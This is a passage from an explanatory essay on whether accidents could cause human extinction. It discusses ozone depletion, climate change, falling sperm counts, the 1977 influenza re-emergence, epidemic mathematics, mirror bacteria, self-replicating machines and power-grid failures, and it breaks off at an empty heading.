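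The original theory concerned a reaction that works best at around 40 kilometres, where free oxygen atoms are plentiful. Most of the Antarctic ozone loss happened much lower. In the polar winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and temperatures drop to around −80 °C, cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the surfaces of these clouds turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split when it returns in spring. The released chlorine then destroys ozone through a different cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms.

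Scientists flew instruments into the vortex in 1987 to check this explanation. On 23 August they found very high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) but little loss of ozone. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone inside the vortex was gone. Chemists had foreseen the danger but badly underestimated it because they had left out a reaction, much as the designers of Castle Bravo had.

Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light through. At the South Pole, a 50 per cent loss of ozone coincided with a 150 per cent increase in UV-B, the part of ultraviolet light that does most of the biological damage. One day in October 1993, UV-B on the Antarctic Peninsula was 25 per cent stronger than San Diego's peak that year. By 1995 the populated northern temperate zone had also lost nearly 10 per cent of its ozone in winter and spring, and 5 per cent in summer and autumn.

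### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day of that second flight, and it required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In the simple model above, a cut of that size would have left the stock growing. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the main industrial countries moved the deadline up to the start of 1996.

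The recovery has been slow, as expected from the gases' long lifetimes. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) adds that old insulation and landfills still leak CFCs, so emissions have continued after production ended.

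WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assess the ozone layer every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), they have published the executive summary of the next assessment and plan to release the full report at the end of 2026.

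The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex and reports an estimate that the hole will recover by the 2070s. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

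The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research showing that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The leaks could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track* recounts that atmospheric monitoring has also detected treaty violations, including illegal CFC production in China. The measurements later returned to normal.

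### If industry had used bromine

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had been extremely lucky. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, he pointed out that bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. Except over the poles in spring, most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in compounds that don't destroy ozone. The equivalent bromine compounds break down quickly, so a far larger share of bromine is active at any time.

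Crutzen argued that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He noted that before 1974 nobody had considered what released chlorine or bromine might do to the atmosphere.

In the stock model, if the gas had been a hundred times as destructive as CFC-11, damage would have begun at 50,000 tonnes instead of the 5 million I assumed above. The warning time would have shrunk from 20 years of releases to two months.

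Industry's choice of chlorine was only partly luck, though. Bromine is rarer and more expensive, and its bonds with carbon are weaker, so many of its compounds are less stable and make worse refrigerants. They also tend to break down sooner. Halon-1211, a bromine compound used in fire extinguishers, lasts about 16 years in the air. If releases of such a gas had stopped, nine-tenths of it would have gone in under 40 years. Crutzen's scenario is a good reason to think the warning could have come too late to prevent a global catastrophe. For that catastrophe to cause human extinction, people would have had to keep releasing the gas after the damage was obvious, or the damage would have had to be unsurvivable.

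### The world without the treaty

Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting substances in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that production of these substances grew by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, yearly production in 2065 would be twelve times its 1980 level, and the stock would never level off.

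In their simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Ozone over the poles became heavily depleted all year round. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer. Laura Revell, a New Zealand atmospheric scientist, describes a worse outcome in UNIAN's *Озоновий шар відновлюється* (2025), with the ozone layer almost completely destroyed by mid-century.

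Ultraviolet light damages plants, which then grow less and absorb less carbon dioxide. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that without the protocol, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. That would leave an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and warm the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0 °C. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so they would cause more warming directly.

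This would have been a global catastrophe, with vast numbers of skin cancers and cataracts, a hotter climate and probably poorer harvests. Neither simulation shows that no one could have survived it. Doubling the radiation that burns skin would endanger people outdoors, but roofs, clothing and ordinary window glass block most of it. In the simulation by Young and colleagues, plants grew less but did not die out. Food is the biggest uncertainty, because neither team modelled how many people farms and fisheries could still feed, and ultraviolet damage, heat and failing ecosystems together might be worse than their separate effects suggest. Even so, some people could have grown crops under glass or chosen hardier plants.

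The simulation also assumes that people would have kept expanding production for decades while their skin burned and their crops were damaged. This assumption is useful for measuring what the treaty achieved, but it is a poor forecast of what people would have done.

### Climate change

Carbon dioxide accumulates too. Oceans and plants absorb much of each release within decades, but about 15 to 40 per cent of a large release stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If emissions stopped, the planet would more or less stop warming, but it would not cool down again for centuries.

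Scientists have understood since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they have measured its rise in the atmosphere continuously since 1958. Emissions grew anyway because almost everyone gains from burning fuel, as in Bostrom's type 2b. CFCs were easier to phase out because only a few dozen companies made them and those companies could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy.

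In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000. He found only two known ways that warming could directly end humanity, the runaway and moist greenhouse effects, in which heat puts more and more water vapour into the air until the oceans evaporate. He thought human emissions were very unlikely to trigger either. MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it is hard to see how even 7 to 10 °C of warming could directly cause civilization to collapse. He expected terrible suffering in poor, hot countries, but thought that richer and cooler regions could adapt and that farmers could use land farther from the equator.

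Sherwood and Huber's results also suggest that humanity would survive 10 °C of warming, since slightly more than half of today's habitable land would stay within their heat limit. MacAskill's claim about civilization is more doubtful, because billions of people would have to move or starve, and it seems optimistic to assume that the cooler countries would carry on much as before.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". They argued that researchers had paid too little attention to warming of 3 °C or more, given how likely it was. One of the possible surprises they listed is that thick banks of low cloud over the subtropical oceans might break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, which added about 8 °C of warming in one model. They worried more about famine, war and failing states than about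 heat alone.

Ord and MacAskill are mostly judging the direct effects, while Kemp and colleagues complain that nobody has properly studied the indirect ones, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. But the complaint is a reason to be cautious about a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. As with the LHC, the chance that an analysis has left something out can easily be larger than the calculated risk. On present evidence, direct extinction from warming looks very unlikely, but the estimate for all routes together is much less secure.

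### Chemicals and fertility

A pollutant could also end humanity by leaving people unable to have children. In *Temporal trends in sperm count*, Levine and colleagues (2022) combined semen studies from around the world and found that average sperm concentration fell from 101 million per millilitre in 1973 to 49 million in 2018. After 2000 it fell by 2.6 per cent a year.

Shanna Swan, one of Levine's co-authors, has said that extending the trend in an earlier version of the study gives a median sperm count of zero in 2045, though she admitted that such extrapolation is speculative. That projection assumes a straight-line decline. If sperm counts instead keep falling by 2.6 per cent a year, they halve about every 26 years and never reach zero. The average would be about 16 million per millilitre around 2060, close to the level the World Health Organization considers low. We cannot tell from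 the data which curve is right forty years ahead, or whether the decline will continue at all.

Even the decline in sperm counts so far is open to dispute. Laboratories have changed how they count sperm, and men who agree to give samples may differ from those who refuse. Sperm counts are also an imperfect guide to fertility, because extra sperm do little to improve a couple's chance of conceiving once the count is above roughly 40 million per millilitre. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, mostly because of contraception, later marriage and the wish for smaller families.

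Some researchers suspect that chemicals that interfere with hormones, such as the phthalates that soften plastics, contribute to the decline. In animals, exposure in the womb can damage male reproductive organs, and some human studies have found similar associations. Obesity, smoking and other changes in how people live may also contribute, and nobody knows how much of the decline any one chemical explains. The body gets rid of phthalates within a day or so, so each person carries only a small amount, which would soon disappear if exposure stopped. Some other industrial chemicals stay in the body for years.

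There is one clear case of a chemical sterilizing people. In 1977, men at a pesticide plant in Lathrop, California, realized that few of them had fathered children recently. Tests showed that many had little or no sperm, and the cause was DBCP, a pesticide they made. The United States banned nearly all uses of it within about two years. Only some of the men recovered.

A chemical could end the species this way only if it made almost everyone infertile, including people in the least polluted places, before anyone worked out the cause. A slow decline would probably affect some people much less than others, and those people would have most of the children in the next generation. The evidence justifies concern about men's health but does not show a threat of extinction.

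### Near miss or success

Those who regard ozone depletion as a near miss can point to how much depended on timing. Lovelock happened to have a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs, and two other researchers worked out the chlorine cycle only in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Thirty years earlier, chemists would have had neither the instruments nor the theory. The British had also been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs, so Farman's team had a normal level to compare with.

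The case for calling it a success is also strong. Molina and Rowland gave their warning eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Governments signed a treaty two years after that report, strengthened it twice in the next five years, and still monitor the air for signs of cheating. They also acted while much was still uncertain.

The ozone case shows that people can detect and correct a slow global harm, so step 3 of the fragility argument often fails for pollution. It does not show that they will do so reliably. People detected the harm from climate change early, for example, but have corrected it only in part. Lists of past pollutants also include only those that somebody eventually noticed, so we can't use them to judge what may be building up undetected now.

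Pollution usually gives some warning because it harms some places or people before others. Ozone was severely depleted over Antarctica decades before it would have collapsed over the tropics had emissions continued, and the workers at Lathrop were sterile while their neighbours were not. To kill everyone, a pollutant would have to give no such warning until a fatal amount had built up, last long enough that stopping production no longer helped, and reach people in every refuge. No known pollutant comes close to meeting all these conditions, though chemists have tested only a small share of industrial substances for effects that take a generation to appear.

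## Microbes and machines that copy themselves

A leaking refrigerator can release only as much gas as it holds, so the harm depends on the size of the leak, whereas a living microbe can multiply after it escapes. One cell of the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram and, in ideal conditions, divides every 20 minutes. If nothing stopped its descendants, they would outweigh the Earth after 132 doublings, or 44 hours. Spilling a million cells instead of one would shorten this by only 20 doublings, or less than seven hours.

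The harm from such an accident therefore depends on whether the microbe can keep multiplying once it is out, and hardly at all on the accident's size.

### What keeps microbes in check

A population grows only while births outnumber deaths. Bacteria in a flask use up their food within a day or so. In soil and water, bacteria compete with other microbes, single-celled predators eat them, and viruses called phages infect them. According to Cooper and Sweere (2026) in *Microbial Primer*, phages are the most common cause of bacterial death. Inside an animal, the immune system kills most of the bacteria that get through the skin or the gut wall. A disease that spreads only from person to person needs a supply of people who have not already had it.

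A small difference in these checks can determine whether a microbe population shrinks or grows. If the average cell leaves 0.99 living cells in the next generation, a million cells dwindle to about 43 after 1,000 generations, but if it leaves 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. People can turn decline into growth without making a microbe any tougher, by bringing it to hosts that have no immunity to it or by separating it from its natural enemies.

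### The influenza that returned in 1977

H1N1 influenza viruses disappeared from humans in 1957, when another type replaced them. In May 1977 H1N1 reappeared in north-eastern China and soon spread around the world. Most of the people who fell ill were under about 20, because older people had been exposed to the virus before it disappeared.

*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* reports that the genes of the 1977 influenza virus were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. The virus had probably spent nearly all of the 27 years in between in a freezer. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so one that had passed unnoticed from person to person for that long should have changed a great deal.

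Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, agree that the epidemic was probably not natural, but conclude that nobody can tell without more evidence whether it came from a laboratory accident, an escape from a live-vaccine trial, or deliberate release as a weapon. Many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes as a mark of the weakened viruses used in live vaccines.

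Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, suggest how the virus escaped. Early in 1976 a swine influenza virus, also H1N1, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The outbreak ended on its own, but fear of a pandemic led the United States to begin a national vaccination programme and other countries to start their own research. China's leading influenza virologist later disclosed that the Chinese military had run large H1N1 vaccine studies that year. Burke and Schleunes think researchers thawed old strains for this kind of work and accidentally released one, which started a pandemic.

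Not everyone accepted this at the time. Pielke's *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out a laboratory leak in January 1978 and suggested a year later that the virus might have come from chickens. The genetic evidence makes a purely natural origin hard to believe, but it can't establish whether the virus came from a laboratory leak or a vaccine trial.

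According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, a WHO meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix virus, because they might spread to people or animals without immunity. The warning did not prevent the pandemic a year later. In 2005, test samples sent to laboratories in 18 countries mistakenly included H2N2, another influenza virus that had vanished, and health authorities told the laboratories to destroy it.

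The 1977 virus caused mostly mild illness in the young, and estimates of the death toll vary widely. Its spread is good evidence that a tiny accidental release can reach the whole world, as step 2 of the fragility argument requires, but the virus came nowhere near killing everyone it reached.

### How many people an epidemic misses

Even a much deadlier virus would probably not infect everyone. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R₀, the number of people whom one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. Suppose that by the time an epidemic ends, it has infected a share z of the population. Each of these people made an average of R₀ contacts close enough to pass the disease on. Spread over the whole population, that comes to R₀ × z contacts per person. If they fall at random, the chance that a particular person had none is exp(−R₀ × z). The people who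 had none are the ones who escaped, and their share of the population is 1 − z, so:

z = 1 − exp(−R₀ × z)

Because z appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. For R₀ = 3, a guess of z = 0.94 makes the right-hand side 1 − exp(−2.82), or 0.9404. This nearly matches the guess, so about 94 per cent of people catch the disease and 6 per cent never do.

| R₀ | Share of people infected | Number who escape, out of 8.2 billion |
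|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 57 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 370,000 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 2,500 |

A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others on average in a population with no immunity. Some people escape an epidemic by luck alone. As more people recover or die, an infected person meets fewer who can still catch the disease. Once each case leads to less than one new case on average, the epidemic shrinks and dies out before reaching everybody.

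The equation gives the number of infections, not deaths. If a disease with an R₀ of 3 killed 90 per cent of those who caught it, about 1.3 billion people would survive, most of them after being ill. To cause extinction, a disease would have to be both extremely contagious and almost always fatal, or leave nearly all survivors unable to have children.

Several of the assumptions behind the table make it too pessimistic, and far more people would probably escape infection in a real epidemic. In the model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas people on remote islands meet few outsiders. Nobody in the model is immune at the start, and nobody stays at home, closes a border or develops a vaccine.

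The model is too optimistic in assuming that the disease passes through the population once and then vanishes. If it could come back, people who had survived by luck would have to be lucky again. With an R₀ of 10, only about one in every 22,000 people now alive would survive, and it is doubtful whether such scattered survivors could find each other and rebuild a population.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen. Opinions differ more about microbes that people have modified. He cites Snyder-Beattie and Millett, who judge extinction mainly from such a microbe to be extremely unlikely, and contrasts their view with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's figure covers more than extinction and mostly reflects concern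 about deliberate release, so it can't serve as an estimate of extinction by accident.

### Diseases that outlast their victims

A disease that depends entirely on human hosts runs short of them as they die. If the microbe can also live in soil, water or other animals, it can survive even after its human hosts die.

Suppose each uninfected person has a 20 per cent chance each year of catching a fatal microbe from the soil, however few people are left. The share still alive after t years is 0.8ᵗ. Out of 8.2 billion people, about 117,000 would be alive after 50 years, and fewer than two after 100. The calculation ignores births, natural resistance and anything people might do to protect themselves. But unlike the epidemic equation, it has no point at which the disease dies out while some people remain uninfected.

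The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, and has killed off whole species. It came from the Korean peninsula, and during the last century people carried it around the world, mainly through the trade in live amphibians. Its spores swim, so a frog can catch it from a pond without meeting another frog. Tadpoles and some hardier species carry it without dying, which keeps the pond infectious while the vulnerable species disappears.

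*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss* (Scheele et al., 2019) linked the disease to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Only 12 per cent of the species that had declined showed signs of recovery, while 39 per cent were still declining. A closely related fungus accounted for just one of the 501, according to the University of Maryland. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not discover the fungus until 1998, so nobody could have cited its spread in time as a reason to stop the trade.

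Lambert and Womack (2020) re-examined the count and found too little evidence that the disease had caused most of the 501 declines, though they did not doubt that it had caused some. They thought many cases relied only on an assessor's opinion. The original team replied that expert knowledge of the species and of how the disease spreads was legitimate evidence, and that their total was probably too low because the disease had also caused declines in undescribed species. The 501 is therefore best treated as a disputed estimate of the number of species affected. The dispute matters less to the fragility argument, which requires only some clear cases in which an accidentally introduced disease wiped out a species. Both sides accept that this fungus does serious harm.

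Even on the higher count, the 90 lost species are only about 1 per cent of the roughly 8,000 amphibian species that scientists had described. The worst losses were among large frogs and toads with small ranges in wet climates. Humans live in every climate and number in the billions, so a disease that can wipe out a frog species living on one mountain may be unable to wipe out humans.

Infectious disease played a part in 31 of the 833 known extinctions of animal and plant species since 1500, or 3.7 per cent, according to a count that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The true share may be higher, because the evidence often disappears with the species. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, two native species of rat died out within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Researchers could link the extinctions to a parasite carried by the black rats only because museums held native rats from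 both before and after 1899. Still, disease rarely seems to wipe out a species by itself, and more often wipes out one that is already rare or confined to a small area.

### Why mirror bacteria might have few enemies

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might escape most of the usual checks on growth. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that nobody should create such bacteria unless convincing evidence emerges that they would be safe. Several of the 38 had once hoped to create them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

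Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. No such bacterium exists today, and one would have to come from a laboratory, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not turn an existing organism into its mirror image.

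A mirror bacterium left alone with suitable food would behave like its ordinary counterpart. But other organisms could have trouble recognizing or attacking it, because living things do both largely through molecules that fit together, as a right hand fits a right-hand glove. A phage that got inside a mirror cell could not copy itself, because the cell's machinery could not read the phage's genes. A predator might swallow the cell but be unable to digest it.

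The immune system has the same difficulty with mirror molecules. It detects bacteria by binding to molecules on their surface, then cuts up their proteins and displays the pieces to cells that organize the rest of the response. In experiments with single mirror proteins, the body has trouble cutting them up and does not reliably make antibodies against them. Adamala and colleagues infer that mirror bacteria could enter through ordinary small breaks in the skin or gut and then multiply almost unhindered, in people and in many other animals and plants. Even without toxins, they could kill by growing unchecked inside the body.

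Adamala and colleagues also fear that mirror bacteria would last a long time in soil and water, travel with animals and people, and evolve into new forms as they spread. They "cannot rule out" a worst case in which lethal infections become common in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They do not give this a probability or claim that every human would die.

People once saw the same isolation from other life as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* notes that Ed Regis and George Church proposed mirror life in *Regenesis* as a contained system that would neither affect other organisms nor catch their diseases. Church later signed the 2024 warning. CFCs had also seemed safe because they reacted with almost nothing.

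### Where the warning could be wrong

No one has studied a mirror bacterium, so the case rests on experiments with mirror molecules and comparisons with other diseases. A mirror bacterium might struggle to find food, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, though some nutrients have no handedness. Cooper and Sweere expect it to grow more slowly than its ordinary competitors but not to starve. Drying out, extreme temperatures and competition for food would limit it as much as they limit other bacteria. The whole threat to ecosystems depends on whether its births would outnumber its deaths in any particular lake or field, and nobody knows whether they would.

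It is harder to predict how well the immune system would work against mirror cells. Some of its defences do not depend on handedness. Certain immune cells swallow foreign particles without recognizing them, and some of the chemicals they use would harm a mirror cell as readily as an ordinary one. How much this helps depends on how the defences work together. Suppose there are three, each of which independently works half the time. The body clears seven infections in eight if any one defence is enough, but only one in eight if all three have to work. The real immune system contains both arrangements, and Cooper and Sweere say it is difficult to predict which would matter more.

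Cooper and Sweere compare infection with mirror bacteria to the infections suffered by people born with immune defects. Two such disorders, each of which disables a large part of the immune response, kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. The comparison may understate the danger, because Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria would evade a wider range of defences than either disorder removes. But it may also exaggerate the danger, because ordinary bacteria have evolved ways of sticking to human tissue and invading it, and a mirror bacterium's versions of these mechanisms would probably not fit human tissue.

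Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that some ordinary bacteria have coats made partly of mirror-type amino acids. An experimental vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless". However, they would not want to rely on this kind of response to survive, because the more powerful responses require the body to cut up the proteins first.

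Imperiale and Casadevall also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. Most microbes do not grow in laboratories, and the usual tests might miss mirror ones. If they exist, other life evidently copes with them, and the risk is smaller than it looks. Imperiale and Casadevall have no evidence for this and do not claim that it is likely. The possibility is worth investigating, but it offers little reassurance unless somebody finds such a microbe.

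Medicine could probably save some patients infected with mirror bacteria. Some antibiotics have no handedness and should still work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that existing drugs can bind less well to mirror targets. Antibiotics also normally rely on the immune system to kill the remaining bacteria, and it might fail to kill mirror bacteria. Even effective drugs would not clear the bacteria from forests and oceans. Cooper and Sweere compare removing them from an environment to removing "ink dropped in water".

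So mirror bacteria might meet step 2 of the fragility argument, and they would make step 4 more likely than an ordinary epidemic would, because they might persist in the soil and infect people who had escaped at first. They could also kill people who were never infected, by destroying crops and livestock. Human extinction would still require the bacteria to grow in nearly every place where people live and to overcome nearly everyone's defences, including treatment, protected shelters and any resistance some people were born with. Nobody has estimated the probability of each of these conditions. The warning makes accidental extinction more plausible than the record of natural diseases does, but not likely.

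### What scientific bodies concluded in 2025 and 2026

Other experts have mostly agreed with the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in summer 2025 to discuss the risks. David Relman, one of the 38, told a forum that he and his colleagues had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their own logic but could not (Stanford CISAC, *Health Policy Forum*). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism. Imperiale and Casadevall reviewed discussions at these and other venues and reported a consensus that the risks far outweigh any benefits.

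The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings, which record what the participants discussed but are not a formal judgement by the Academies. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the scientists behind the warning use to organize meetings, requested the workshop. Sweere, who co-wrote *Microbial Primer*, works for the fund. The people giving the warning have therefore also organized part of the examination of it. That is no reason to think they are wrong, but it makes the German review more valuable as an outside check.

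The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers doubt the wisdom of a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible. Adamala and colleagues think it is at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) discusses the difficulty of deciding exactly which research to forbid. Adamala and colleagues want research to continue on single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

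People would lose little by delaying the creation of mirror bacteria, which offer few benefits they could not get in safer ways. Even a small chance of irreversible global harm therefore justifies not making them. Containment would be a poor substitute. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which people exposed themselves or others to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. Doctors can isolate and treat patients after an ordinary escape, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be permanent.

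Scientists have so far responded to the risk of mirror life much earlier than they did to CFCs. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several US funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and the scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now trying to create it. Because the risk is now known, it no longer fits Bostrom's type-0 vulnerability, which requires a hidden risk. But the restraint is mostly voluntary, and it would have to last for decades while the work became easier.

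### Self-replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The machines would number more than 68 billion after ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if their raw materials lasted. He warned that tough machines that could eat almost anything could spread like pollen and consume all living things within days. People called this the "grey goo" problem, though nobody has built anything close to such a machine.

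Robert Freitas examined the physical limits on self-copying machines that consume living matter in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). The machines would need energy and the right chemical elements, could spread only as fast as they could travel, and would give off heat. He assumed that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. On that assumption, he found that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months to consume all life.

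A rough calculation supports him. All living things together contain about 10¹⁵ kg of dry matter, so consuming them would release 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, or about 5.3 × 10⁷ seconds, that is 3.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about as much heating as doubling carbon dioxide causes. If the machines finished in three days, the heat would be more than twice the average sunlight reaching the planet, so they could not work that fast without being noticed.

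The machines' heat could still kill people by warming the planet before the machines had eaten everything. Freitas's result matters mainly for step 3, because it gives people a signal to look for and possibly some months to act. He thought careful monitoring would allow an effective defence, but this is much less certain than the heat, because it depends on weapons against machines that nobody has designed.

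Drexler later changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories using molecular machinery would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild. A factory can be fixed in place, run on specially prepared chemicals and have no ability to evolve, so an accident could not turn it into a replicator that feeds on forests. They thought somebody could still build such a replicator deliberately, but that it would be very difficult and bring little benefit, and they recommended prohibiting it. They considered new weapons a more serious danger, because these would be easier to build and governments would have a reason to fund them.

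## Failures that spread through power, food and trade

When supply systems break down, people die because food, water and medicine no longer reach them. In 1800 about a billion people lived on Earth, and most of them farmed. Today more than half of the world's 8.2 billion people live in towns and cities, and few of those could feed themselves where they are. A breakdown could become a catastrophe through a cascade, in which a failure in one part of a system causes failures in the parts that depend on it. This section starts with electricity because nearly every other service needs it.

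### What stops when the power fails

Offgrid's *National Advisory* quotes a US government advisory council's report on catastrophic power cuts. The council expected a long outage to bring down drinking water, sewage treatment, communications, financial services, transport and fuel. These services fail at different speeds because only some have backup tanks or batteries.

| What stops | Why | When it starts to matter |
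|---|---|---|
| Card payments and cash machines | Tills and data links need power | At once |
| Filling stations | Electric pumps lift the fuel from underground tanks | At once for drivers, within days for deliveries |
| Mobile phones | Batteries at the masts run down | 2 to 8 hours |
| Cold storage at home | Food warms up | About 4 hours in a fridge, up to 2 days in a full freezer |
| Tap water and sewage | Pumps stop and raised tanks drain | Hours in tall buildings, a day or more elsewhere |
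| Hospitals | Generators run out of diesel | 1 to 4 days without a delivery |
| Food shops | Lorries stop coming | 3 days to a week |
| Fertilizer and farm machinery | Factories and refineries stop, and farms use up their stocks | The next planting season |
| Harvests | Crops get less fertilizer, water and pest control | Within a year, and worse the year after |

The times are rules of thumb and vary widely from place to place. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* summarizes a book by Petermann and colleagues, who interviewed experts about each sector but lacked the resources to model how the sectors would affect each other. These interactions matter because later failures undo the precautions against earlier ones. A waterworks may have a diesel generator, but refilling it requires a tanker, a depot with working pumps, and a driver who can be reached by phone. The NSW Government (2025)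 advises Australians with electric water pumps to store water before an outage, and its *What is an outage* suggests keeping cash. Both precautions are sensible for a day or two but of little use to a city in the third week of a blackout.

Lack of water would kill first, within days. Many people would drink from rivers, which by then would be contaminated with untreated sewage. Hunger would take longer to kill, and the number of deaths would depend on what happened to farms.

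In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated how harvests would change if electrical grids failed worldwide. They compared current yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans around the world with the fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery used in each place, then calculated yields without those inputs. In the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia might lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose much less. Losses could be larger than estimated, because Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include modern crop varieties, and farmers without diesel might be unable to work all their land.

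Even the worst of these averages would leave a surprising amount of food. If 48 per cent of the roughly 3 billion tonnes of cereals that the world uses each year disappeared, about 1.56 billion tonnes would remain. At 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram and 2,100 kilocalories per person per day:

1.56 × 10¹² kg × 3,500 ÷ (2,100 × 365) ≈ 7.1 billion people

But this assumes that nobody feeds grain to animals, none of it rots, and it reaches everyone who needs it. In a world without fuel, payments or telephones, much of the grain would stay near the fields where it grew. Most deaths would therefore come from the failure of transport and trade, and people in large cities far from farmland would be in the greatest danger.

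### Perrow and the organizations that rarely fail

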